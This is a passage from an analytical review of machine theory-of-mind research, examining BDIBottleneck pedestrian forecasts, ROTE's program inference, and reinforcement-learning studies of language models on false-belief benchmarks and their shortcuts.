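Relative to the planner, BDIBottleneck did worse on new pedestrians than on seen ones, but AuxContext's performance dropped more. The size of BDIBottleneck's drop is uncertain because the planner is only an approximate ceiling. The planner uses only the context to learn about a pedestrian, whereas BDIBottleneck also trained on about 136 trips by each seen pedestrian. Part of its drop may therefore come from losing the benefit of this training, which no model could have had for new pedestrians.

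The result also depends on how much of the path the model is given. With 90% of the path and familiar beliefs, BDIBottleneck was 9.2 points below the planner on seen pedestrians and 11.0 below on new ones. With 25% of the path and new beliefs, the gap grew from 5.4 points on seen pedestrians to 12.5 on new ones. Early in a walk the path gives little information, so the forecast depends most on knowing the pedestrian's preferences. At that stage AuxContext was slightly more accurate than BDIBottleneck on new pedestrians (17.5% versus 17.3%), and its gap to the planner grew less.

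BDIBottleneck had its highest score, 38.0%, when both the pedestrian and the belief pattern were new. The two kinds of novelty did not compound each other. But this condition may not have been the hardest, because the false beliefs leave most destinations unchanged and a pedestrian with five places ruled out has fewer destinations to choose from.

None of these networks has fully learned that a walk ends at its destination. At 100% of the path the pedestrian is standing at the destination, yet BDIBottleneck identifies it only 55.6% of the time for seen pedestrians, while the planner is right 93.1% of the time. Doering and colleagues explain that the path encoder averages over all the steps, which reduces the influence of the last one. A better encoder might improve every network and change their ranking.

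With 15 pedestrians in each group, the 3.8-point difference between BDIBottleneck's gap and AuxContext's is well within the roughly 8-point margin of error estimated earlier for a study of this size. The published significance tests compare BDIBottleneck only with the two networks that had no labels, not with AuxContext. Halfway along the path, BDIBottleneck's lead over ContextGoalPredictor isn't significant for either group of pedestrians, even though the test treats every trip as independent. From 70% of the path onwards, the lead is significant for new pedestrians.

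### A repeat that reversed the order

Doering and colleagues also retrained BDIBottleneck and AuxContext with several versions of the belief loss. With the default settings and five training runs each, AuxContext was right on 25.3% of seen pedestrians' trips and BDIBottleneck on 19.6%. With a loss that gives more weight to places the network predicts poorly, AuxContext scored 24.8% and BDIBottleneck 19.5%.

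This contradicts the main results, where BDIBottleneck led AuxContext on seen pedestrians at all ten path lengths. The table for the repeat doesn't state how much of the path the models saw, but because BDIBottleneck led at every length, that can't explain the reversal. Chance variation between training runs is also unlikely to explain it, since the difference of 5.7 points has a standard error of about 1.7 if the runs are independent. The researchers suggest that the raw embeddings contain useful information that doesn't fit through the bottleneck. This could explain why AuxContext did better in the repeat, but not why it did worse in the original comparison when trained with the same loss.

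BDIBottleneck also varied more between runs, with a standard deviation of 3.6 points compared with 1.3. The repeat has no reported scores for new pedestrians, so AuxContext could still have had the larger gap. But the claim that the bottleneck makes forecasts more accurate rests on one set of training runs, and a similar set did not reproduce the result.

### What the model knows about beliefs

Doering and colleagues removed one part of the bottleneck at a time to see which ones help. Accuracy fell substantially without desires, but without beliefs it stayed within one point of the full model's for both seen and new pedestrians, and was slightly higher at several path lengths. They argue that the belief outputs are meant to let users ask what a pedestrian would do with different beliefs, and that false beliefs are too rare in this simulation to affect accuracy much. The 13.5% figure supports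 the second point. But they report the comparison without beliefs only for familiar belief patterns, and the belief outputs should help most with new patterns.

The belief predictions themselves are weak. The network is right about 76% of the time on whether a pedestrian thinks a place is open, but a program that always answered "open" would be right about 86% of the time. A more informative measure is F1, which combines precision, the share of places called closed that the pedestrian does think are closed, with recall, the share of such places that the model finds:

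F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On this measure, the model scores 0.39 for seen pedestrians and 0.40 for new ones. Doering and colleagues compare its F1 with zero, the score for calling every place open, and conclude that the model can detect false beliefs. That baseline is too low, because *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) proves that a classifier with no information gets its best expected F1 by answering "yes" every time. Here, that means calling all 24 places closed, which has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.135, for an F1 of 0.24.

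A program can do better still if it knows which closures were common in training. Study 1 and 2 are closed in three of the eight patterns, and seven other places (food 1 and 2, social 1 and 2, and exercise 1 to 3) are closed in two. Suppose a program always calls these nine places closed, whoever the pedestrian is and whatever they have done. Each pattern occurs equally often, so on an average trip 2.5 of the nine guesses are right, out of 3.25 places that the pedestrian thinks are closed:

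precision = 2.5 / 9 = 0.28

recall = 2.5 / 3.25 = 0.77

F1 = 2 × 0.28 × 0.77 / (0.28 + 0.77) = 0.41

This assumes the published F1 pools all the trips. If it does, a fixed list that ignores the pedestrian does as well as the model. The model's equal scores on seen and new pedestrians are then not evidence that belief inference carries over to new agents, because the list would also score the same on both.

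Another test had a similar result. When Doering and colleagues set every predicted belief to "open", the destination forecasts changed by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.024, but when they shuffled the predicted beliefs, the change was only 0.002. If the network had inferred different beliefs for different pedestrians and relied on them, shuffling should have changed the forecasts more. The network seems to have learned mainly which places pedestrians tend to think are closed, and much less about which pedestrians think so.

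The researchers attribute the low F1 to a shortage of examples, and tested this with a "dense" version of the simulation that adds patterns with up to 12 closures. F1 rose to 0.52, but nearly 30% of the beliefs were false in this version, so calling every place closed would score 0.46. The model's lead over that guess fell from 0.15 to 0.06. More false beliefs made the forecasts depend more on the belief outputs, with a divergence of 0.054 when all the outputs were set to "open" and 0.012 when they were shuffled.

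The bottleneck's advantage in the main results therefore probably comes from the desires it represents. Good accuracy in the two cells with new beliefs doesn't show that the model inferred the pedestrians' false beliefs.

### Editing desires

A model can predict behaviour without treating mental states as causes. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) calls this associative theory of mind, and gives the example of passing the Sally-Anne test by assuming that people look for things where they last saw them. A model with causal theory of mind should also be able to predict what would happen if a belief or desire changed. Editing a belief or desire predicted by BDIBottleneck and rerunning the goal head tests whether it can do this. If the edit has the right effect on forecasts for held-out pedestrians too, the link the model learned between mental states and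 action also holds for them. The test doesn't work on AuxContext, because editing its predicted beliefs and desires leaves its forecast unchanged.

Doering and colleagues replaced each pedestrian's predicted preferences with a profile for one activity, such as eating, and kept the predicted beliefs and the first half of the path. They measured how much the probability of the places for that activity rose. The table shows the average rise over the five activities that the pedestrian was not pursuing.

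| Replacement profile | Seen agents | New agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the preferences predicted for trips with that activity | About 15 points | 13.5 points |
| Equal preference for that activity's four places and none for any other | 34.4 points | About 33 points |

The rise was significant for nearly all combinations of old and new activity, and the effect was almost as large for new pedestrians as for seen ones. This is the study's best evidence that part of the model carries over to new pedestrians.

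But the rises are much smaller than the simulator's rule implies. A pedestrian who likes only the four food places always goes to one of them, so the total probability of those places should rise to 100%. Before the edit, the five other activities had at most 100% between them, or 20% each on average. The average rise should therefore have been at least 80 points, but it was 34.

The current path probably explains much of the shortfall, because it goes straight into the goal head and still points towards the original destination. Koh and colleagues warned that such a side channel prevents clean edits, because it may carry information about the concept the user has changed. The replacement profile is also more extreme than the preferences in the training data, so the goal head may not have learned how to respond to it.

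A side channel can make corrections less effective on unfamiliar inputs. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) corrected the predicted concepts in several image classifiers. The corrections improved accuracy on familiar images, but they helped classifiers with a side channel less when the images had added noise. Even with every concept corrected, these classifiers were less accurate on noisy images than on familiar ones, while classifiers without a side channel were equally accurate on both. The new pedestrians walk the same campus in the same way as the old ones, so their paths should resemble those BDIBottleneck was trained on. The model responded similarly to edits for both groups, but it may not do so for pedestrians who move differently.

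### Editing beliefs

To test beliefs, Doering and colleagues selected trips to one of the pedestrian's three favourite places. They marked the true destination as closed and the other places for the same activity as open, and again kept only the first half of the path. The true destination's probability fell by an average of 1.5 points for seen pedestrians and 2.4 for new ones. The other places for that activity gained about 0.6 points in both groups.

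The model lowers the probability, but by far too little. In the simulator, a pedestrian never goes to a place it thinks is closed, so the probability of it going there should have fallen to zero. Even a forecast spread evenly over the 24 places would give each one 4.2%, and would have to fall by 4.2 points to reach zero.

When each pedestrian's results are averaged into one value, the fall for seen pedestrians is no longer significant (95% interval from a fall of 2.6 points to a rise of 0.1). The fall for new pedestrians is still significant, at 2.3 points (interval 1.3 to 3.4). The gains for other places are no longer significant in either group. The researchers therefore rely mainly on the results for new pedestrians. They suggest that the network learns less from an unfamiliar pedestrian's path, which leaves more room for beliefs to affect the forecast. But the two intervals overlap, so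 the edit may work equally well for both groups.

### Do the edits predict what pedestrians would do?

After an edit, the model's forecast can move in the right direction and still miss the pedestrian's new choice. Doering and colleagues therefore made the same edit to the model and to the simulated pedestrian, let the simulator draw a new destination, and checked whether the model had predicted it.

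| Edit | Seen agents: top prediction correct | Seen agents: among top five | New agents: top prediction correct | New agents: among top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desire, original simulation | 9.0% | 33.4% | 9.5% | 36.0% |
| Belief, original simulation | 8.9% | 37.2% | 8.2% | 35.1% |
| Desire, dense simulation | 18.1% | 43.3% | 21.5% | 47.2% |
| Belief, dense simulation | 6.4% | 34.7% | 7.7% | 36.8% |

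Five random guesses out of 24 places would include the right one 21% of the time, so the model did better than chance, and about equally well for both groups. But an edited desire corresponds to one activity, available at only four places, so a program that listed those four should always include the simulator's choice. The model often missed it, probably because it still relied on the first half of the old walk, whereas the simulator made a new choice.

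In the original simulation, marking the destination as closed also failed to lower its probability, which rose by 0.16 points for seen pedestrians and 0.10 for new ones. These rises are tiny, but they are in the wrong direction and inconsistent with the results of the earlier edits. This test covered all the trips, not only those to a favourite place. It also had 2,400 cases, five times the 480 test trips, which suggests that it used the five less accurate networks from the repeat.

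The researchers also tested whether the unedited model could detect a change in a pedestrian's belief or desire from behaviour. They gave it the first half of a new walk that the simulator had generated after the change. In the original simulation, the model's top prediction after a change of desire was right 9.6% of the time for both seen and new pedestrians. After a change of belief, it was right 17.5% of the time for seen pedestrians and 14.0% for new ones.

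### What stayed the same

The new pedestrians had new preferences, and some had new combinations of false beliefs. They still walked the same campus, chose among the same 24 places and six activities, and picked destinations and routes by the same rules. BDIBottleneck also has a built-in output for each of the two things that differ between pedestrians, because its designers wrote the simulator. As with HBToM, the results can't show what would happen if agents differed in a way the designers had not anticipated, such as taking scenic routes or going wherever their friends went.

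Testing BDIBottleneck on a new place would require changing its design. The model has one belief output and one desire output for each of the 24 places, so a café that opened next year would have neither. Doering and colleagues suggest replacing these outputs with a component that can score any list of places. They also note that the model infers a pedestrian's beliefs once per trip, so it can't represent someone who reaches a café, finds it open and changes their mind.

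For real people, researchers would also need a substitute for the labels. Doering and colleagues propose estimating a person's desires from the places they have visited. For beliefs, they suggest looking for people who change their route only after a public announcement of a service disruption. Such evidence would be noisy for any one person, and the model did poorly at identifying who believed what even when trained on the exact beliefs.

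## Predicting agents with inferred programs instead of beliefs and desires

BDIBottleneck has separate outputs for desires and beliefs. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) instead try to infer the whole procedure an agent uses to make decisions. Their method, ROTE (Representing Others' Trajectories as Executables), uses a language model to write short Python programs that would behave as the agent did, then runs the most probable ones to predict the agent's next action. ROTE would have to write a new program for a pedestrian who took scenic routes, but the design of the model could stay the same.

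The idea of predicting agents with programs comes from routine behaviour. A driver who sees someone waiting at a crossing can use the rule "wait for the green light, then go" to predict what that person will do, without knowing where they are heading or what they believe. Like a structured model, a ROTE program has explicit parts and a fixed procedure for getting from them to an action, but the parts needn't represent desires or beliefs. For an agent that paces between two walls, the only internal variable might be its current direction.

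### From behaviour to a program

ROTE gives a language model the agent's past observations and actions and a description of the environment. It instructs the model to write a concise program that works like a finite-state machine, with a few internal states, such as "searching" and "carrying", and rules for switching between them. ROTE normally collects 30 such programs. In one version, the language model first summarises the agent's behaviour in words.

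Bayes' rule then weights the programs:

P(program | behaviour) ∝ P(program) × product of P(action | program, observation) over the observed steps

This is the same calculation as in inverse planning, except that the hypotheses are complete programs instead of goals passed to a shared planner. Each program outputs one action per situation. ROTE assigns that action a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε equally among the other actions, so a wrong prediction lowers a program's weight without ruling the program out.

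For example, suppose there are six possible actions and ε is 0.1. A correctly predicted action then has probability 0.9, and each other action has 0.02. An agent takes four steps left, reaches a wall and steps right. The language model has written two programs:

| Program | Before any steps | After four steps left | After the step right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to the wall, then right to the far wall, and repeat | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
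| Left to the wall, then clockwise round the edge | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.05 |

Both programs predict the steps to the left, so those steps don't change the weights. The second program predicts a step up at the wall, so the step to the right greatly lowers its weight. The combined forecast gives another step to the right a probability of 0.86.

For P(program), ROTE uses the probability that the language model assigned to the program's text, which tends to be lower for longer programs. The language model had already seen the behaviour when it wrote the program, so this probability isn't a true prior. ROTE counts the same evidence twice, which could make it overconfident. Jha and colleagues report only accuracy, which doesn't measure overconfidence.

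ROTE also replaces programs that predict none of the observed actions correctly, which helps when it has few candidate programs. Once it has good programs, it can predict many steps ahead by running them, whereas a language model prompted directly has to generate new text for each step.

### What was held out

Most of the experiments use Construction, a 10-by-10 grid with walls and coloured blocks. Jha and colleagues wrote ten programs to act as agents. Seven patrol the grid, for example in an L shape or a snaking path, and three do something with the blocks, such as carrying a green one to a corner. Each program produced 100 trajectories of 50 steps.

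The researchers compared ROTE with three other methods. Behaviour cloning trains a neural network, here one modelled on ToMnet, to copy agents' actions. AutoToM combines a language model with inverse planning. In direct prompting, a language model reads the observed behaviour and names the next action. The methods had seen different things before each test:

| Test | Behaviour cloning trained on | The other methods received | What was new |
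|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agents | 900 trajectories of the same ten scripts | The opening of the test trajectory | The trajectory |
| New environment | The same 900 trajectories | 20 steps by the agent in another environment | The environment |
| Human players | Apparently the same 900 trajectories | The first 20 steps of the person's play | The people, but not their ten tasks |
| Household simulator | The simulator's training tasks | The episode up to its second-last action | The tasks, but not the kind of agent |

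The scripted test therefore evaluates behaviour cloning on seen agents. ROTE was not trained on the ten scripts, so every agent was new to it, although Jha and colleagues used 20% of the data to choose some of its settings. They also note that language models' training data includes plenty of code for grid worlds and the agents in them. No method has a score on both seen and held-out agents, so the study doesn't measure a generalisation gap. It could have done so by training behaviour cloning on eight scripts and testing it on the other two.

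### Accuracy in the grid and the household

The table gives each method's best accuracy across three language models. ROTE's figure is also the best of its four versions, which favours it slightly, but its default version still scored 47.9% on the scripted agents.

| Method | Scripted agents, next ten actions | Human players, next ten actions | Household agents, next tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 16.7% | 16.7% | 5.3% |
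| AutoToM | 20.2% | 15.6% | 5.0% |
| Direct prompting | 34.0% | 17.6% | 33.3% |
| ROTE | 52.2% | 32.9% | 53.7% |

ROTE's lead over AutoToM is weak evidence against inverse planning. With two of the three language models, AutoToM scored exactly zero in every test. Random guesses would have done better, so AutoToM probably failed to produce usable answers. A hand-written inverse planner for the grid would have been a stronger baseline.

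ROTE was significantly more accurate than behaviour cloning in every comparison, though Jha and colleagues show behaviour cloning's accuracy only in graphs. The result is impressive for the scripted agents, because the behaviour-cloning network had trained on so much of their behaviour. However, the network received the grid as an image of 70 by 70 pixels, while ROTE's programs received the exact positions of the agents, blocks and walls.

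ROTE's results depended heavily on the language model. Its 52.2% came from a version of DeepSeek specialised for code. With a general version of the same size, its best score on the scripted agents was 31.2%, not far above direct prompting's 26.6%. In the household test, ROTE scored 11.4% with the general version, while direct prompting scored 33.3%. ROTE's advantage depends on the model writing programs that run and make sense. That should be easier with current models than with those tested, which had at most 16 billion parameters.

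In the transfer test, ROTE observed a scripted agent for 20 steps, then predicted ten of its actions in a different environment using the same programs and weights. It was less accurate than in the original environment but still beat all three alternatives (p < 0.001). A rule such as "go left until you reach a wall" applies to any layout, so a correct program can be reused without observing the agent again. The result is useful evidence about new environments, but the agent was the same in both, so the test doesn't measure how well ROTE predicts unseen agents.

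### Do scripted agents favour a method that infers scripts?

The scripted test suits ROTE. The agents were finite-state machines, and the language model was told to assume this, so the programs it could write always included a correct explanation. HBToM had a similar advantage on BIB because it already had variables for the differences between agents.

The agents' behaviour was also repetitive. Jha and colleagues checked whether ROTE was merely exploiting this, and found that its accuracy had a correlation of 0.30 with how often agents revisited a state and 0.06 with how often they repeated an action. They call both correlations extremely low, but that understates the 0.30. Neither figure shows how well a simple rule would have done, and the comparison does not include a rule that always predicts the agent's previous action. If an agent takes nine steps from one wall to the other and then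 turns back, it repeats its previous action eight times out of nine, so this rule would be right on 89% of its steps.

The human data only partly answer the objection. Ten people each acted out the ten scripts for 30 steps per script, interpreting them without seeing the code. This added mistakes and differences of interpretation, and ROTE's accuracy fell from 52% to 33%. But the people were following scripts because the experimenters had asked them to. The result therefore shows that ROTE can handle a script performed imperfectly, but not that people choosing their own goals behave like scripts.

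Jha and colleagues also describe ROTE as reaching human-level accuracy, based on a study in which 25 people predicted the human players' actions. They give a significance test only for a separate study, in which people predicted the scripted agents. That test found no significant difference between ROTE and the people, but this doesn't establish that they were equally accurate. In both studies, the people also had different conditions from ROTE, because they had watched three other trajectories by the same agent and predicted five actions instead of ten. When predicting the human players, ROTE did better than people on some repetitive tasks, such as moving in an L shape, but people were much better at predicting a clockwise patrol and a player moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

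The household test is a better answer, because nobody wrote a script for its agents. It uses the simulator from *PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024), which was built to study how robots and people share chores and has 100,000 tasks in 60 houses. Language models control the agents, which see only part of the house and have to plan tasks such as clearing the toys from a bedroom. ROTE's 20-point lead over direct prompting on this test can't come from its programs being designed to match the agents' scripts.

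But the test is undemanding. It scores one prediction per episode, the type of the second-to-last action, such as "pick" or "place", without its object. Some types are probably much more common than others at that point, and the study doesn't report how often guessing the most common type would have been correct. One of the inferred programs that Jha and colleagues print predicts "explore" whenever that tool is available, and otherwise tries "pick", "place" and "wait" in that order. It keeps no record of the agent's task. A program like this could score well by capturing the usual order of a chore, without inferring anything about the particular agent. The agents are also an imperfect substitute for people, since Chang and colleagues found that they coordinate badly and lose track of what they have done.

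*RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) later tried the approach on more complicated agents. These were 75 programs, each 29 to 443 lines long, that language models had written to play games such as poker and BattleSnake. Twelve language models watched the hidden programs play and tried to reconstruct them over five rounds of revision. They could also write opponents designed to provoke informative moves. On new games, the reconstructions closed between 34% and 72% of the distance between a simple starting program's actions and the hidden program's.

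Rahmani and colleagues also tested a method based on ROTE, which wrote five programs after a single round of observation and weighted them. With GPT-5, its average distance from the true actions (where 0 is a perfect match) was 0.23, compared with 0.16 for repeated revision without the specially designed opponents. Revising a program against its mistakes seems to work better than weighting a few first attempts, though the original ROTE uses 30 programs. Program inference therefore isn't limited to short patrols, but the targets are still fixed programs, and Rahmani and colleagues warn that real agents may adapt or hide what they are doing.

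### How far people behave like programs

Evidence from puzzles suggests that short programs can describe a good deal of human behaviour. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) studied people's wrong answers to puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. A language model made small edits to a correct program for each puzzle, and the researchers kept the edited programs that produced the same wrong answer as a person. The edited programs reproduced 49% of the wrong answers they considered, with about three edited lines on average.

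These programs also tended to be shorter than the correct ones, by more than the editing method alone would explain, which supports ROTE's preference for short programs. But LeGris and colleagues searched for each program after seeing the answer, so the 49% is the share of answers that some program could reproduce, not the share that could have been predicted. For half of the reproduced answers, at least two different programs fitted, and these might give different predictions of the person's next answer.

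A search for programs that predict behaviour towards an opponent can lead back to something like mental states. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) used data from 411 people who played 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against simple computer opponents. An automated search looked for programs that predicted the players' moves well and were easy to understand. The best program predicted people's moves about as well as a recurrent neural network and better than a model the researchers had adapted from behavioural game theory.

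The simplest of the good programs kept a table of how well each move had worked and counted the opponent's past moves to forecast the next one. The count works much like a belief about the opponent, and the table somewhat like a set of preferences, although the search didn't have to include either. Wang and colleagues caution that these programs are hypotheses about how people decide, and that they describe the average player.

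They also ran the search on games played by language models. The best program for people predicted the language models less well than the programs found for those models, even after the researchers refitted its numerical settings, and the reverse was also true. This bears on the first premise of the argument for structure, that agents differ in their preferences and beliefs but share one decision rule. If people and language models use different rules, a model with one fixed rule will be wrong about at least one of them, and ROTE's ability to write a new rule for each agent becomes more useful.

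### Which structure suits which agents

Jha and colleagues propose a range from automatic behaviour, which suits strict scripts, to goal-directed behaviour, which may need reasoning about intentions and beliefs. They tested this by varying how strictly the programs had to follow the form of a finite-state machine. With the code-specialised language model, the results were:

| Required structure | Scripted agents | Human players | Household agents |
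|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 47.9% | 29.6% | 53.7% |
| Moderate | 43.6% | 31.0% | 47.2% |
| Severe | 45.7% | 30.4% | 44.0% |

The drop from 53.7% to 44.0% in the household fits their proposal and is more than twice its standard error. With Llama, however, the severe version had the highest household score. Jha and colleagues also conclude that moderate structure suits human players best, but it beat light structure by only 1.4 points, with a standard error of about 2.6, and Llama did best with light structure. The idea is plausible, but these results support it only weakly.

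Different model structures are likely to suit different agents. An inverse planner that treats goals as places would do poorly on an agent that paces between two walls, because it would have to infer a new goal each time the agent turned. A two-line program describes that agent completely. The planner is better suited to someone walking to a favourite café. If roadworks block the usual street, it can predict a detour, while a program that lists the usual turns would predict the wrong route. A program can also call a route planner, as three of the ten scripted agents did, but then it contains a goal.

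Programs can represent beliefs too. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) presents memo, a programming language with statements for what an agent thinks, chooses and observes. In one example, Zoe goes to a bar where she hopes to find Ali. If they meet, the program updates her belief about where Ali works, since people tend to choose a bar near their office. Jha and colleagues suggest that if beliefs are just dispositions to act, inferring a program's internal states amounts to inferring beliefs. They acknowledge they haven't tested whether ROTE's programs match the way people reason about minds.

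The difference matters when an agent's beliefs change. Carla's ten lunches at B fit the program "go to B" perfectly, but they fit "go to A on most days, unless you have heard that it is closed, in which case go to B" equally well. A preference for short programs favours the first, which will be wrong on 70% of days once she learns that A is open. The second predicts her return, but only because it includes a condition that represents her belief about whether A is open. ROTE could write either program. Its grid experiments couldn't show which it would choose, because the agents saw the whole grid and never acted on a false belief.

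## Language models: training on belief questions and adding inverse planning

Theory-of-mind tests for language models are mainly about false beliefs. In a typical test, the model reads a short story and answers a question about it. For example, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a colleague replaces the oat milk with almond milk while Noor is busy. A first-order question asks whether Noor believes the pitcher contains oat or almond milk. A second-order question asks what one character thinks another believes, and some datasets include questions up to fourth order.

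Nearly every story has new characters, so in a trivial sense every agent is held out. But the characters have no past episodes, and anyone in Noor's place would believe what Noor does. When researchers in this field report results on held-out data, they usually mean that something else is new:

- the form of the question, such as listing everyone who knows a fact instead of answering yes or no
- the depth of nesting, such as second-order questions after training on first-order ones
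- the setting, such as a hospital instead of a house
- the dataset, which usually changes the stories and the questions together

These tests can show whether a model has learned how people's beliefs follow from what they see and hear, which is part of the rule that agents share. They provide little evidence about whether the model can learn what one individual wants.

### Training that helped only on the training datasets

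*Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (Sarangi and Salam, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with about seven billion parameters. The model writes out its reasoning and then an answer, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. An output earns 1 point for a correct answer and 0.1 for following the required format, regardless of whether the reasoning is sound.

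The training questions came from three datasets, 900 from each. Hi-ToM has template stories about people moving objects around, FANToM has conversations that people join and leave, and ExploreToM has stories generated to be difficult for language models. Sarangi and Salam trained a separate model on each of the seven possible combinations of datasets. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of these models and for the untrained model, which they prompted to reason step by step.

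| Trained on | Hi-ToM | FANToM | ExploreToM | OpenToM (held out) | FANToM lists (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.4 | 27.0 | 57.5 | 59.2 | 43.0 |
| Hi-ToM | 82.9 | 18.5 | 56.9 | 59.9 | 45.8 |
| FANToM | 41.7 | 91.5 | 54.4 | 59.9 | 40.9 |
| ExploreToM | 37.1 | 14.5 | 85.1 | 60.0 | 43.2 |
| All three | 81.2 | 92.0 | 81.1 | 59.4 | 41.8 |

Training on one of the three datasets raised the score on that dataset by 28 to 65 points. It lowered the scores on the other two in all six cases, by up to 12.5 points, although the smaller drops could be due to chance. On OpenToM, a dataset of longer stories, the seven trained models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%. With 600 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 4 points, so none clearly differs from the untrained model's 59.2%.

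The benefit of training disappeared even when only the form of the question changed. The model trained on FANToM's two-choice questions scored over 90% on them, but it did slightly worse than the untrained model when it had to list the characters who knew a fact.

Sarangi and Salam concluded that the model had learned some pattern in the templates when it improved on more deeply nested questions. Training on first-, second- and third-order questions from Hi-ToM raised its accuracy on fourth-order questions from 34.2% to 94.2%. But it answered only 73.3% of first-order questions correctly, and those should be easier for a model that reasons about beliefs.

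### Removing the shortcuts

*From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) identified one such pattern. In Hi-ToM, a question might ask where Ana thinks Ben thinks Carla thinks the marble is. The answer is nearly always where the marble was when Ana left, whatever Ben and Carla saw. This rule gets 95% of all questions right and 99% of the third- and fourth-order ones.

The rule can't fully explain the earlier results, though. A model that followed it exactly would also get about 90% of the easier questions right. But when Sarangi and Salam trained a model only on fourth-order questions, its first-order score fell from 65.8% to 35.0%, so that model must have learned something else as well.

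Zhong and colleagues looked for shortcuts in eight datasets. They showed a language model some questions with their answers, asked it to propose simple rules, and ran each rule as a program on other questions. A rule counted as a shortcut if it scored at least 20 points higher than guessing or always giving the most common answer. They also measured how well surface features, such as answer length, predicted the correct answer. Four datasets failed the audit, including all three that Sarangi and Salam had used for training. In ExploreToM, for example, two rules about the rooms and containers mentioned in the story answered 87% of the questions.

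The researchers then trained the same Qwen model on datasets that had passed. They compared reinforcement learning, in which the model writes out its reasoning, with supervised training, in which it learns to give the correct answer directly. The scores are percentages.

| Trained on | Tested on | Untrained | Supervised | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenToM | OpenToM, household stories | 46.4 | 83.1 | 89.1 |
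| OpenToM | The same kinds of story in a hospital, museum or airport | 46.3 | 76.0 | 88.2 |
| OpenToM, first-order only | OpenToM, second-order | 45.7 | 65.3 | 74.3 |
| OpenToM | ToMATO, a dataset of conversations | 67.5 | 56.8 | 70.4 |
| OpenToM | ExploreToM | 62.0 | 63.5 | 71.0 |

The strongest result is for new settings. The untrained model scored about the same in old and new settings, which suggests that the new stories were about as difficult as the old ones. After supervised training, the model scored 7 points lower in the new settings, but after reinforcement learning it scored only 1 point lower. The pattern was similar on MMToM-QA, which combines text with videos of people looking for things at home. After supervised training, a version of Qwen that accepts video scored 7 points lower in five new settings, such as a medieval castle. After reinforcement learning, it scored 2 points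 lower. But changing the setting doesn't change the logic of the story, so this is a mild test.

Reinforcement learning scored higher than supervised training on second-order questions whether or not the models had trained on them. Its lead was 9 points when they had not. When Zhong and colleagues trained models on first- and second-order questions together, reinforcement learning scored 87.7% on the same second-order questions and supervised training scored 77.3%. Leaving second-order questions out of training therefore lowered the score by 13 points for reinforcement learning and 12 for supervised training, so the 9-point lead doesn't show that reinforcement learning generalises better.

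Transfer from OpenToM to other datasets was even weaker. The 9-point gain on ExploreToM is hard to interpret, because that dataset failed the audit and the trained model may answer some of its questions using a shortcut. On ToMATO, which passed the audit, the gain was 2.9 points. Training on ToMATO itself raised the score by 22.5 points, to 90.0%, about eight times as much.

The two studies used different training algorithms and amounts of data, so shortcuts may not explain all of the difference between them. But Zhong and colleagues also applied their own method to ExploreToM and tested the model on Hi-ToM. The model's score fell from 43.6% to 35.3%, a drop similar to the one Sarangi and Salam found. This is good evidence that the choice of training data matters. But the audit can't prove that a dataset is free of shortcuts, because it finds only those that a language model proposes or that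 the surface measures detect.

### Written reasoning as a loose kind of structure

Reinforcement learning didn't help by itself. When Zhong and colleagues trained the model to answer without writing any reasoning, it scored 78.7% on OpenToM, lower than with supervised training. When the model does write out its reasoning, it can name what each character saw and believes, much like the explicit variables of a structured model. But the answer doesn't have to follow from that reasoning. In about 15% of the errors the researchers examined, the reasoning was correct and the model still chose the wrong answer.

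In *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2026), Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues tried to strengthen this link by training models to write a short rule before answering, such as "if Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk, Noor will use it". Across four datasets and five sizes of Qwen model, models trained this way scored 7.2 points higher on average than models trained with free-form reasoning.

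Most of the gain came from datasets with known shortcuts. It averaged 11.7 points on Hi-ToM and 11.2 on ToMi, both of which failed the audit by Zhong and colleagues, but only 2.3 on OpenToM, which passed. A shortcut is easy to express as an if-then rule, and Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their reward doesn't check whether the rule is true or whether the answer depends on it. They also tested each model on other questions from the dataset it had trained on, so the study doesn't show whether the rules help with new datasets.

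### Letting a language model choose the variables

Inverse planning does force the answer to depend on the inferred mental states, but someone has to write the model. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, gave this job to a language model, GPT-4o. It turns the story into a timeline and proposes the fewest mental variables that could answer the question. For each variable it suggests a few possible values, such as oat milk and almond milk for Noor's belief. It also estimates the probabilities that connect the variables, such as how likely Noor would be to use the pitcher given each belief. A program then combines these estimates with Bayes' rule and scores the result:

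utility = −(entropy of the answer) − (cost per variable × number of mental variables)

Entropy is high when the probability is spread evenly over the possible answers. If the utility is too low, AutoToM tries adding variables, such as the character's goal or observations, and keeps the one that raises the utility most. If that doesn't help enough, it includes an earlier step of the story. For Noor, the first model gave each kind of milk a probability of 0.5, which has an entropy of 0.69. The revised model gave oat milk a probability of 0.9, which lowered the entropy to 0.33.

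This score rises with a forecast's confidence, whether or not the forecast is accurate. In the example of Carla's ten lunches at B, the forecast of what she would do on hearing that A was open has an entropy of 0.29 under the visit counter and 0.62 under the belief model. AutoToM would therefore score the visit counter higher, because it is more confident and has fewer variables, although its forecast was less accurate. A language model might still propose a belief variable at the start, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that AutoToM sometimes leaves out a variable it needs.

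They compared AutoToM with GPT-4o alone and with three reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. AutoToM itself was not trained on these datasets. The scores are percentages.

| | ToMi | BigToM | MMToM-QA | MuMA-ToM | Hi-ToM | Average |
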